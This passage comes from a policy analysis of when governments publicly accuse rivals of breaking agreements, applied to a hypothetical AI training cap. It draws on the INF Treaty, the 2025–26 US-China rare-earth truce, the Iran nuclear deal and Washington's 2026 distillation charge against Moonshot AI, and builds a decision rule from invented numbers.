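In the example of states A and B, A's AI companies gave up their largest training runs when the cap took effect. If A's government announces that B is secretly conducting one, those companies have official proof that their restraint is helping a rival. They would demand release from the cap, probably with support from investors and many legislators. After the INF finding, Congress took more than three years to order a new missile, and the Pentagon then had to develop it. A's laboratories would already have chips, engineers and plans for the next model, so they could start much sooner.

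A government may also think that a small lead would be decisive. An AI system that could do much of AI research might help build its successor, and the country that had it first might pull further ahead. Nobody knows whether progress would compound in this way, but A's defence minister could not confidently say about a small AI lead what Mattis said about the Russian missile. If both governments believe that second place is worthless, neither will wait for inspectors to settle the dispute, and R becomes very large.

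Other members of the agreement would react as well. A distant state might have no reason to fear B's AI model, but it would learn that a leading power had ignored the cap, and might conclude that its own companies could too. An AI agreement with several members would fit Carnegie and Carson's model better than the INF Treaty does.

### Fourteen months at the pace of AI

The speed of AI development also makes it riskier to stay silent. Russia took about eight years to go from first testing its missile to deploying it, so 14 months of private talks took up a fairly small part of the programme. A secret AI training run could start and finish in that time.

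The task horizon is a rough measure of AI progress. It is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If task horizons double about every four months, roughly the recent pace, they grow about elevenfold in 14 months (2^(14/4) ≈ 11.3). At that pace, if a model could have completed a one-day task in May 2013, its successor in July 2014 could have completed a task of more than two working weeks. If task horizons doubled every seven months instead, they would still grow fourfold over the same period.

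This trend describes public models. A covert project might progress more slowly because it has to hide its chips and can't recruit openly, or faster if a government gives it whatever it needs. A model that can do tasks eleven times as long also doesn't give its owner eleven times the power. The 14 months exclude the time Washington spent on its own analysis before it approached Moscow, which was more than a year even counting from the end of 2011.

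Silence may not prevent a race, because A's companies could learn about B's run from a leak, or B could reveal its model when it is ready. R should therefore count only the risk that the accusation adds. Suppose that a race would do 100 units of harm, exposing a real breach would do 100 units of good, a false charge would do 50 units of harm, and trade and politics don't matter. If an accusation makes a race 70 per cent likely and silence makes it 20 per cent likely, R is 50 and A needs to be 67 per cent sure of a breach before it accuses B. If the secret would probably come out anyway, and silence leaves a 60 per cent chance of a race, R is only 10 and the threshold falls to 40 per cent.

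These invented numbers are based on the assumption that A can still achieve something by exposing the run. Early on, publicity might lead chip suppliers to cut B off, or might persuade B to stop. Once B has the finished model, accusing B can't take the model away, but it could still prompt A's laboratories to race to match it. So when a technology advances quickly, A has a strong reason to decide early, though accusing B is not always the better choice.

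### Confronting the violator in private

A government can also tell the violator what it knows and give it a chance to stop before anyone else finds out. South Korea is an encouraging precedent. When the United States detected South Korea's nuclear weapons programme in 1975, it privately threatened to withhold loans and military aid, consulted possible suppliers and let officials leak the story to newspapers without openly criticising Seoul. South Korea suspended the programme in December 1976. But South Korea depended on the United States for its defence, and no leading AI power depends on its main rival in that way.

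Private talks with Russia achieved very little. The White House counted more than 30 meetings over nearly six years. In 2014 Russia complained that Washington had offered no details, and Washington later supplied some, including the names of the companies that made the missile and the coordinates of its tests. Coats says Russia kept asking for more to work out how the United States had detected the violation. In the AI case, A could give B the address of a data centre and the dates when it drew full power, without exposing an informant.

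Russia also faced no deadline until December 2018, when Washington gave it 60 days to comply. By then Trump had announced that the US would leave the treaty, so Moscow had little reason to think that compliance would save it. The administration had made a more credible threat a year earlier, when it began treaty-compliant research on its own ground-launched missile and said it would stop if Russia complied. A could do something similar by reserving chips and power for a large run and telling B that the run would start on a fixed date unless B admitted inspectors to the suspect site. But A's preparations could look like a breach too, and the companies involved might not want to stop.

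The two governments would also need to agree on what B must do to put things right. In January 2019 Russia offered to display the 9M729, but Washington insisted on its destruction because nobody could confirm a missile's range by looking at it. Watching B delete a forbidden model would prove less than watching a missile being cut up, because B could keep a copy. A would therefore have to confront B during the training run, when inspectors could still halt it and secure the records. The confrontation would also alert B to hide the evidence, so A should ask for access within days.

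Private talks can also become an excuse for not acting. The INF Treaty had a standing commission for compliance disputes, but Washington did not call it to discuss the missile until October 2016, more than two years after the public finding. An AI agreement could require a party to take its complaint to a joint commission within 30 days, and require the commission to publish the complaint 30 days later if the dispute remained open. If task horizons doubled every four months, they would grow by about 40 per cent in those two months. But the rule would also force governments to publicise breaches that nobody could reverse. In Carnegie and Carson's cases, Washington hid such breaches when it expected other states to follow suit.

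## A leader's signature deal and the silence over Chinese rare earths

Washington was slow to accuse Russia of violating the INF Treaty, but the president at the time had not negotiated it. A leader who negotiated an agreement has more to lose by admitting that the other side is breaking it. In mid-July 2026, Bloomberg reported that members of President Trump's trade team believed China was cheating on the trade truce Trump had personally struck with Xi Jinping, and that the United States was not going to do much about it.

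### What officials told Bloomberg

The Bloomberg story, which NDTV Profit republished, is about rare earths and other critical minerals. Regaining access to them was a central American aim in the truce the two leaders agreed in Busan, South Korea. In private, staff at the White House and the Office of the US Trade Representative acknowledged that Beijing was not keeping the deal as the administration understood it. People familiar with these discussions said the trade team had kept a "code of silence" since Busan. Officials complained among themselves but were reluctant to criticise China publicly and risk another trade war.

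Some officials believed that Trump was especially unwilling to raise objections that might endanger his plans to host Xi for a state visit in September. Officials also worried that Xi might retaliate in a way that could shake the markets before the November midterm elections, or might cut off the minerals altogether. In April, China's commerce ministry announced rules threatening to punish companies and countries that moved supply chains out of China, and Washington did not denounce the rules.

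These claims about motives come almost entirely from people Bloomberg did not name. An unnamed American official dismissed them as uninformed and said the administration raised compliance problems with China and was resolving them, but conceded that China was complying with some parts of the deal better than others. The evidence of a shortage is firmer. In a June survey by the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies, members said some rare earths were "nearly unobtainable". Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, had sent executives to Beijing to ask why its materials weren't arriving.

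China denied cheating, said its export controls complied with international rules, and accused the United States of breaking the truce by restricting Chinese companies. Washington had kept taking some measures against Chinese firms, including the Pentagon's June listings and several actions by the Federal Communications Commission. One of Bloomberg's sources said Trump had objected to China's threats against American companies when he met Xi in May.

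### From "power grab" to "passing grade"

Public statements support part of Bloomberg's account. In October 2025, before the truce, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called China's new export restrictions a "global supply-chain power grab", according to Lawder and Shalal's *Greer, Bessent blast China's rare earths curbs*. Reuters' *China still drags its feet on rare earths sometimes, says Greer* reported that in May 2026, while in Beijing for a summit, he gave China "a passing grade". A few days later Bessent called China's performance on minerals "satisfactory, but not excellent", according to The Straits Times' *US not in a hurry to extend China trade truce* (2026). But shipments of yttrium, dysprosium and terbium were about 50 per cent below their level in the year before China imposed controls, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Trump leaves Beijing with no rare earth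 deal confirmed*.

US officials admitted a shortfall of minerals from China but avoided calling it a breach, so "code of silence" is too strong if it means that nobody said anything. A week after the Bloomberg story, Greer told senators that the flow of minerals was "not as much as we would want" (Seth, 2026, *US not getting enough critical minerals from China, Greer warns Senate*). On 30 July Bessent posted that he had told the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, that the United States expected Beijing to "fully meet its commitments" (Transport Topics, 2026).

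Trump himself was warmer. In July he told a NATO summit that he was a "big fan" of Xi. In September he played down reports that Iran had used Chinese satellite images to target strikes, including one in Jordan that killed three American soldiers. "They basically do what we do," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *What Donald Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping has—and hasn't—achieved* (2026), an article from The Economist. The difference in tone could also have been a negotiating tactic, with Trump praising Xi while his ministers pressed for concessions.

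### A promise that only Washington published

Whether China broke the deal depends on what it promised. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) described the agreement as "a massive victory". It said China would issue general licences for exports of rare earths and several other minerals, and called this the "de facto removal" of Chinese controls. But the Chinese commerce ministry's statement did not mention general licences, according to a line-by-line comparison in Geopolitechs' *General License for Rare Earths and Critical Minerals*.

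Under Chinese law, a general licence lets an approved exporter ship specified goods to named customers repeatedly for up to three years. The ministry still chooses which exporters qualify. Geopolitechs concluded that the controls would remain and that the only change would be licences lasting longer than the previous six months for eligible companies. If so, slow licensing would violate the deal as Trump announced it, but not necessarily as Beijing understood it.

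Even the American wording has changed. The White House page now refers to controls imposed "since 2023". When the South China Morning Post reported on the fact sheet in November 2025, it dated the controls to April 2025 and October 2022.

The truce's farm promises are much easier to judge than those on rare earths. China agreed to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year, and in May 2026 it also promised to buy $17 billion a year of other farm goods. In September Bessent said publicly that Beijing was meeting the soybean target but falling behind on the other goods, according to The Business Times' *US, China agree to extend trade truce by two months* (2026). China had bought only $3.9 billion of those goods in the first seven months of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump-Xi Jinping Summit* (2026), although the first year's target was reduced because the promise dated from May.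 There is no published figure for how much rare earth China must deliver. Bessent and Greer met Chinese negotiators half a dozen times over a year, but the negotiators refused to put anything specific about raw materials in writing.

Vague terms suited both leaders at first. Trump could tell Americans that he had ended the controls, while Xi kept the licensing system that gave him leverage and announced no such concession at home. When shipments fell short, neither had to admit that the deal had failed, because Trump could point to the minerals that were arriving and Xi could say that his ministry was approving eligible applications.

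The same thing happened after the Beijing summit in May. Trump claimed "fantastic trade deals", but the analyst Henry Sanderson told S&P Global (2026) that the wording of the White House fact sheet suggested China would keep its licensing system. When Bessent announced the channel for AI incidents in September, China's state news agency, Xinhua, at first acknowledged only that the two sides had discussed AI.

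This vagueness is defensible. If Washington had insisted in Busan on a specific tonnage of rare earths, there might have been no truce, and American factories might have received less. Greer said in May that American officials contacted their Chinese counterparts whenever a company reported a problem and found them "constructive". Several large shipments of yttrium had recently arrived. In July he said that no American factories were closing for lack of rare earths.

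### What changed after the summits

Xi's state visit in September produced no progress on rare earths, according to the Cyprus Mail opinion article *Trump-Xi meeting just kicked can down the road* (2026). Monthly Chinese exports to the United States had stayed at around 500,000 kilograms for a year. Washington did respond by keeping the truce extension short. China had wanted the truce to last until the end of Trump's term, but the two sides extended it by only two months. Greer said in November that they had earlier agreed on two six-month extensions but chose the shorter period because of compliance concerns, according to EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026).

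The administration's language sharpened on 6 November, three days after the midterms. AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026) reports that Greer and Bessent told He in a call that China must carry out its commitments, and that both departments publicised the demand. Bessent wrote that he had stressed the importance of China "fully and immediately honoring its commitments". Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that on 9 November China extended its suspension of the controls it had announced in October 2025. The extension kept the restrictions from getting worse but left in place the earlier controls that were holding up shipments.

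Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November without agreeing a further extension. Greer said the next day that an extension would depend largely on whether China delivered rare earths in the "volume and pace" that the United States needed. He also said Xi had acknowledged the need to respond to American requests for licences. By late November, Washington was no longer quiet about the shortfall, but it had not yet imposed a penalty. It had also just renewed all 178 of its tariff exemptions for Chinese goods, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends China Tariff Exclusions as Bessent Seeks Busan Results* (2026).

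### The president's interest and the country's

A president might defend a deal to protect his reputation, a planned summit or his party's chances in an election. In the decision rule, these motives count towards L, the leader's political loss, while the country's need for the minerals counts towards T, the trade at risk.

The dates offer a rough way to tell these motives apart. If officials were mainly protecting the state visit, they should have become more outspoken after Xi left Washington on 25 September. If the election was the main reason, they should have done so after 3 November. If they feared losing the minerals, neither date should have mattered much, since the United States depended on China as heavily in November as in July.

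The timing fits the election best, but only loosely. Bessent had demanded full compliance in July, before either event. The truce was also close to expiring by November, which gave Washington an occasion to press its case. The Bloomberg story may have encouraged officials to sound tougher. The complaint of 6 November came less than two weeks before Shenzhen, so the prospect of another summit did not prevent it.

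The motives also overlap, because a market crash before an election hurts pension savers as well as the president's party. Washington delayed a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan to avoid disrupting the September meeting, which looks like a clearer case of putting the summit first. But Trump also called the package a "very good negotiating chip", so he may have thought the delay would win something for the country.

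The case is therefore fairly good evidence that officials thought Trump's personal stake mattered, but weak evidence that it decided the policy, because T was large enough that another president might have kept quiet too. Officials' beliefs about a leader still have an effect, though. If they think the president doesn't want to hear that his deal is failing, they may soften or withhold a report, and he never has to make the decision himself.

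Frequent summits make this pressure harder to escape, because an official who waits until after one summit to raise a breach may find the next already scheduled. Trump and Xi planned four meetings in 2026, and The Economist observed that the lure of the next meeting gives both sides a reason to stay calm. After the September visit, David Perdue, the American ambassador to China, said that its best accomplishment was "in some ways" to "continue the conversation" (IBC World News, *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives*, 2026).

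### An AI deal worth a Nobel prize

An AI agreement between Trump and Xi would probably become a personal achievement too. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", and Xi said Trump's efforts would "go down in history", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

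*Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), another Economist article, opens with a proposal by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that Trump and Xi should receive the Nobel Peace Prize for an AI deal. Altman made the remark in an interview with *Fortune* on 11 September, and Ma (2026) published it the next day in *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*. Altman said he thought the two presidents would win the prize together "if they could agree on something that should be easy to agree to". He wanted rules on development, testing and monitoring that developers must meet before they proceed, and oversight by both countries or an international body to catch anyone who broke them.

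Cole Salvador, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, had already argued on 15 May that strong AI agreements with China would earn the president the prize. Salvador (2026) added in *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* that technical verification could spare the United States from trusting China blindly.

The prospect of a prize might help get an agreement signed, which is presumably why both men mentioned it. It would also raise L before inspectors had checked any data centres. If the Nobel committee honoured the leaders for signing, a later announcement that one had cheated would embarrass both.

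Altman thought the agreement could fit on one page. That is enough room to state that neither country will take a reckless risk with AI, but hardly enough to define a training run, set a threshold and explain what inspectors may see. He may have meant that the leaders would agree on the principle and leave the details to officials. Trump and Xi handled rare earths in much the same way, and a year later their officials still had no specific commitment in writing.

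Suppose the president of state A negotiated the cap on training runs and has called it the greatest achievement of his career. Five weeks before he meets B's leader, analysts tell him they are 80 per cent sure that B's government is conducting a forbidden run. Exposing a real breach would be worth 100 to the country (V), and a false charge would do 50 in harm (F). Any accusation would also do 40 in harm through lost trade and a renewed race (T and R). If the president sets his own interests aside, he should accuse B if he is more than 60 per cent sure of a breach (90 / 150).

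In this example, which uses invented numbers, the president would lose 60 politically by admitting that the deal had failed. If he stayed silent and the breach came out anyway, he would lose 80, because voters would also learn that he had hidden it. L is his loss from speaking minus his expected loss from silence. If there is a 25 per cent chance that the breach comes out while he still cares about the consequences, L is 40 (60 − 0.25 × 80) and he needs to be 87 per cent sure before speaking, so he keeps quiet. If the chance is 75 per cent, L falls to zero and he speaks. A leader's pride in a deal therefore sometimes makes him enforce it, because he may prefer catching the cheat to looking like a dupe.

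Rare-earth shortages were hard to hide because customers noticed them and customs offices published export figures. A secret training run causes no shortage for customers to notice, so A's president could hide it more easily.

### Trump and the Iran nuclear deal

A leader who dislikes an agreement has the opposite incentive. In 2015 President Obama's administration and five other powers reached a deal with Iran that limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Trump attacked the deal throughout his 2016 campaign. On 8 May 2018 he announced that the United States would leave it, although International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments.

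In the decision rule, L was negative for Trump because condemning his predecessor's deal would please his supporters. A negative L lowers the standard of proof. If the president of A loses office to a rival who would gain 60 by discrediting the cap, and nothing else changes, the threshold for an accusation falls from 60 to 20 per cent. If the rival would gain 90, the threshold falls to zero, and he would make the accusation without any evidence.

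The comparison supports but doesn't prove the argument about personal stakes. Trump had other objections to the Iran deal, including that some of its limits would expire and that it did not cover ballistic missiles. The United States also traded very little with Iran, so T was small, whereas China could have closed American factories. And Trump did not leave the deal at once. His administration certified to Congress twice in 2017 that Iran was complying, before he refused to certify it a third time that October.

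Vague language can help a deal's opponents as well as its author. In April 2017 Trump complained that Iran was not living up to the "spirit" of the agreement, which inspectors could not test. Officials made a similar complaint about China and rare earths in 2026, but only in private. The Iran deal ran to more than 150 pages with its annexes, and its limits were detailed enough for inspectors to say whether Iran was meeting them. That detail made it harder to invent a breach, but it couldn't prevent a hostile president from withdrawing.

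### If the leader who signed the cap leaves office

B would know when A holds elections. It might expect the president who negotiated the cap to tolerate some cheating, and would have a reason to finish any secret run before a less friendly successor took over. China's wish to extend the trade truce to the end of Trump's term may reflect a similar calculation. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that Beijing hoped to paralyse American policy towards China while Trump was politically weak.

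A new president of A would also inherit the intelligence files. He could publish evidence that his predecessor had withheld, and blame his predecessor for the silence and B for the breach. That might deter an outgoing president from hiding a serious violation, but it could also tempt his staff to leave the evidence inconclusive so that his successor would have nothing to publish.

A change of leader in A could also harm B, even if B had kept its promises. Iran lost much of its sanctions relief after the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal, even though inspectors had found that it was complying, and in 2019 it began to exceed the deal's limits. If B expects A's next government to abandon the cap whatever B does, it gains less by complying now. It might keep a team and a stock of chips ready for a large training run, and A's analysts could easily mistake those preparations for cheating.

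Negotiators could take part of the decision away from the leaders by requiring inspectors to publish their findings on fixed dates. A leader who had made the deal would then find it harder to hide a breach, and one who opposed it would have to explain why he was leaving an agreement that worked. The other powers could stay in the Iran deal after Washington left in 2018, but a cap between A and B alone would end as soon as either withdrew.

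## Why Washington publicly accused Moonshot AI in July 2026

In July 2026, while American trade officials were saying little about rare earths, the White House accused the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI of theft. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X on 22 July that the company had copied from an American model and obtained restricted American chips. He did so even though the administration had reasons to keep quiet, since the trade truce was in force and Xi was due in Washington two months later.

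### What Kratsios alleged

Moonshot, a Beijing startup, had unveiled its Kimi K3 model five days earlier. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download them. The company said K3 came close to Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model. According to AsiaOne, Kratsios wrote that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3. In distillation, a developer asks another company's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers.

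According to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, Kratsios also said that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between methods of access "to avoid detection". He accused Moonshot of acquiring servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and using more of them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

He published no evidence that Fable's answers had gone into K3, as Chow (2026) pointed out in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. The day before, Bessent had said on television that American authorities were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. That could be strong evidence, but outsiders can't check it without seeing the watermarks.

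AI researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot had had enough time to copy Fable. Hamit (2026) reported that some experts doubted such a recent model could have been the main source of K3's abilities, but Kratsios didn't claim that it was. Developers build a model's basic abilities in a long first stage called pretraining, then refine them in post-training, where another model's answers are more immediately useful. So Moonshot could have used Fable's answers late in K3's development even if it had finished most of the work before Fable came out.

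Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* in The Business Times. That could be true even if Moonshot also trained K3 on some of Fable's answers. The Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded".

It was also unclear whether everything Kratsios described was illegal. American rules already required a licence to export these chips to companies headquartered in China. But the law on renting the same computing power in a third country was less settled, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Commerce Department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. Moonshot may therefore have broken the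 rules by acquiring servers but not by renting them in Thailand.

### The evidence came from Anthropic

Anthropic had accused Moonshot five months before Kratsios did. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and said they targeted skills such as coding, reasoning and controlling a computer. It acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use on their own models, but objected to rivals taking its models' answers through fake accounts and from countries where it doesn't offer the service.

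Anthropic can learn a lot from its own account records, but they don't show what happened to the answers in Beijing. The February figures also predate Fable, so they make Kratsios's charge more plausible without proving it.

In April the State Department ordered a global diplomatic push to draw attention to distillation by Chinese companies, including Moonshot. In its cable, which Reuters saw, the department argued that distilled models may look comparable on some tests but "do not replicate the full performance of the original system". So Washington was taking its complaint about Moonshot to other governments three months before Kratsios's post. Under Carnegie and Carson's broad definition of publicity, the exposure would probably date from April.

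In June Anthropic wrote to two senior senators to accuse Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 25,000 fake accounts and 28.8 million exchanges, Tom's Hardware reported. Anthropic wanted the government's help. Export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation, according to *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026), and Anthropic was preparing to go public. It had good reason to be angry if the charges were true, but it also stood to gain if Washington restricted its cheaper rivals.

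More evidence has emerged since July. In September Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation campaigns by Chinese developers, including Moonshot. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract protected reasoning from its models and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. In November a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. If the source is right, distillation was a regular part of Moonshot's work, but that doesn't establish that Moonshot used Fable to build K3.

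### No penalty for Moonshot

On the day of Kratsios's post, Bessent wrote that he was considering sanctioning Moonshot and adding it to the Entity List. Senior officials then spent weeks debating what to do about Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. The options included sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the models' makers, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

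OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their models closed, wanted restrictions on Chinese rivals, but executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that the two companies would use the issue to secure their own market position. Jensen Huang of Nvidia defended open models in his first post on X, two days after Kratsios's accusation. After the outcry, the administration backed off for the time being and focused on making American models more competitive.

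Industry officials had not expected hard measures before Xi's visit in any case. When he came in September, chip export controls were largely absent from the talks, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). The lobbying and the summit were both reasons to delay such measures, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

The Commerce Department added seven companies to the Entity List on 23 November, but Moonshot was not among them. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) names a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba among the seven. Alibaba called that listing "erroneous" and said the subsidiary had never diverted restricted chips, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. As of early December, Washington is not known to have sanctioned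 Moonshot or put it on the Entity List.

Moonshot therefore received a public accusation and no known penalty aimed at it. DeepSeek, whose listing Washington had stalled, got much the same treatment.

### Why Kratsios could speak

Washington risked little by accusing Moonshot. Kratsios named a company and did not say that the Chinese government had ordered or known about the copying, which would have been a much more serious charge and harder to prove. Beijing defended Moonshot, but Xi did not have to answer for the copying personally, and his visit went ahead.

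Unlike a formal finding in the ring-magnet dispute, Kratsios's post also triggered no sanctions law, so the White House could accuse Moonshot on social media and decide about penalties later.

Anthropic had already published its account of what Moonshot did, which also made the decision easier because officials could repeat the general charge without exposing a spy or an intercepted message. The claims about Fable and the chips in Thailand may have rested on secret intelligence, which might explain why Kratsios gave no details.

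K3 also gave officials a reason to act quickly. Singh's *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* reports that Chinese models had accounted for at least 30 per cent of business use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, every week since February. Moonshot was preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong and reportedly expected a valuation of about $50 billion. A White House accusation might make customers and investors hesitate even if no sanctions followed. It would also give Americans a reassuring explanation for how a Chinese startup had nearly caught up.

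Trump had no AI agreement with China to defend, and an accusation would not end any mutual restraint, because both countries were already racing to develop AI. He had also said repeatedly that the United States must "win" the AI race, so accusing a Chinese competitor suited his politics.

The decision rule from the first section helps explain why a government might accuse a company and then not punish it. The numbers here are invented, and L is negative because accusing a rival is popular at home.

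| | Accuse the company | Accuse and sanction it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of exposing a real breach (V) | 40 | 60 |
| Harm from a false charge (F) | 10 | 20 |
| Trade at risk (T) | 10 | 50 |
| Harm from a renewed race (R) | 0 | 0 |
| Leader's political loss (L) | −10 | −10 |
| Certainty needed | 20% | 75% |

A government that is 50 per cent sure the charge is true would make the accusation but take no further action. It would also make the accusation at 30 per cent, when it thinks the charge is probably false.

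The Moonshot case is therefore strong evidence that trade ties and an approaching summit don't always stop a government from making a public accusation. It is weaker evidence of how a government would respond to a broken treaty, because Moonshot had violated no agreement between the two countries. If Trump and Xi had signed a cap on AI training and Moonshot had broken it, Kratsios would have been announcing that the president's own deal had failed.

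### The November rule on remote access

Washington's next major step, a rule on remote access to advanced chips, affected Moonshot without naming it. The Commerce Department filed the rule on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule took effect on the day of the meeting.

The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world that use the controlled American chips. Suppliers and operators need a licence if a data centre provides more than 12 million units of computing power, on the department's scale of chip performance, to a company with its own or its parent's headquarters in China. That is roughly what 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between buildings. The National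 Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their use changes. Most shipments of advanced chips to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence as well.

To enforce this, Commerce has to establish who the customer is and how much computing power the customer can use. It doesn't have to prove that Moonshot distilled Fable, or even that Moonshot trained a model. If a data centre won't supply enough information about its customers, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. This resembles treating obstruction as a breach in itself, an idea discussed in connection with the Krasnoyarsk radar.

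Even so, 750 H100s training at the rate assumed earlier would pass 10^22 operations, the reporting level in MIRI's draft agreement, in a little over nine hours. The Commerce rule is meant to slow Chinese companies down, and it would still allow many training runs that a strict treaty would forbid or require a country to declare.

The rule could still hurt Moonshot, which rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to Reuters' source. If it loses all overseas access, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more. It has been looking for computing power in Europe and reportedly dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia. The loss of access is not yet certain. In guidance on 1 December, the Commerce Department gave some existing operators until 17 February 2027 to get permission and said it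 would review requests case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

Bessent had been pushing for action for months, but Trump's courtship of Xi had slowed it down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Trump described one side of the argument to reporters as "you don't want to insult China" and declined to say which side was right. Washington acted on the eve of a summit with Beijing, after the midterm elections had passed and the scandal over Huang and the former Megaspeed executive had helped wipe nearly $1 trillion off technology shares in a day. Officials who wanted to act had needed both the change in the political calendar and the scandal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence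 Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual way for a department to present its own policy.

### Accusing too soon

Rivalry can make a government accuse too quickly or too slowly. Kratsios may well have been right about Moonshot, but he made the charge five days before the company was due to release K3's parameters, which would let outsiders examine the model. A short wait might have produced evidence that other governments could check.

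It is especially easy to make a premature accusation of distillation because the two countries have no agreed test for it. They would first have to agree on which kinds are improper and then find a way to gather evidence, as The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) notes. A resemblance between two models doesn't prove distillation, because a model can pick up another's phrases from answers that people have posted online, and two companies can arrive at similar designs independently. The company that says it is the victim has the best records, but in this case it competes with Moonshot.

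A false charge against Moonshot would have hurt the company and made Washington's next charge less believable, as happened after Yellow Rain. The damage would be far greater under an agreement to cap AI training. If state A wrongly accused state B of a secret training run, the charge could end the cap as easily as a true one. B would also learn that compliance had not protected it, and might then start the run it had been accused of. Staying silent about a real run is dangerous too, since B could finish the model before anyone objected. But A can speak up as soon as the evidence improves, whereas it may not be able to restore the cap after a false charge.

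On present evidence, premature accusation looks like the greater danger in disputes about AI companies while no agreement exists. The accuser gains at home, the accused is a competitor, and nobody has a deal to lose. An agreement would reverse some of these incentives because the leaders who signed it would have a deal to protect, but American companies would still want Washington to act against Chinese rivals.

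The joint commission proposed earlier, which would allow 30 days of private discussion before publishing a complaint, would help with both problems. If Washington had lodged its complaint against Moonshot on 22 July, the 30 days would have ended on 21 August. Researchers would probably have had more than three weeks to study K3 by then, and Xi's visit would still have been a month away. Anthropic could have shown the commission its account records, and Moonshot could have shown where its training data came from. Either company might have refused, because the records would reveal how Anthropic detects fake accounts and how Moonshot builds its models.

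## What the cases share and how the pressures combine

In July 2026 Washington publicly accused Moonshot AI of theft while its trade officials kept quiet about rare earths. The president, the trade truce and the approaching state visit were the same in both cases, so none of them can explain the difference. The table below compares all six cases on the points that matter for the decision rule. Its ratings are rough judgements.

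| Case | Clarity of evidence | Who was blamed | Trade at stake | Fear of escalation | Leader's stake | Public accusation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–89 | High | Soviet state | Low | Low | Low | Yes | None specific to the radar |
| Ring magnets, 1996 | High on the sale, low on who knew | Company | High | Some, over Taiwan and Korea | Unclear | No finding against Beijing | Loans frozen for about three months |
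| Salt Typhoon, 2024–26 | High | Chinese state and its contractors | High | Trade war | High, after the truce | Yes, before the truce | Sanctions on the spy ministry shelved |
| INF missile, 2013–19 | Disputed, then high | Russian state | Low | High | Some | Yes, after 14 months of private talks | US withdrawal five years later |
| Rare earths, 2025–26 | High on the shortage, low on the promise | Chinese state | High | Trade war | High | Muted until November | Only a shorter truce extension |
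| Moonshot AI, 2026 | Mixed and mostly unpublished | Company | Moderate | Low | Low | Yes, within days | None aimed at Moonshot |

Washington made a clear public accusation in four of the six cases but rarely imposed a penalty. The quickest penalty, the 1996 loan freeze, came in a dispute where Washington never formally found China at fault. A government that overlooks a violation may therefore accuse the violator publicly and then do little about it.

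Clear evidence was neither necessary nor sufficient for action. Washington had a strong case over Salt Typhoon and still shelved the sanctions. It accused Moonshot without publishing its evidence, and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House's account (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

### Why no case isolates one cause

Each of the first five cases illustrates one pressure, but most involved others too. In 1996 Washington was unsure what Beijing had known, but it also had exports to protect and wanted China's help over Korea. The rare-earths dispute combined a vague promise, dependence on Chinese minerals and a president's pride in his own deal. Any one of these pressures might have been enough to keep officials quiet.

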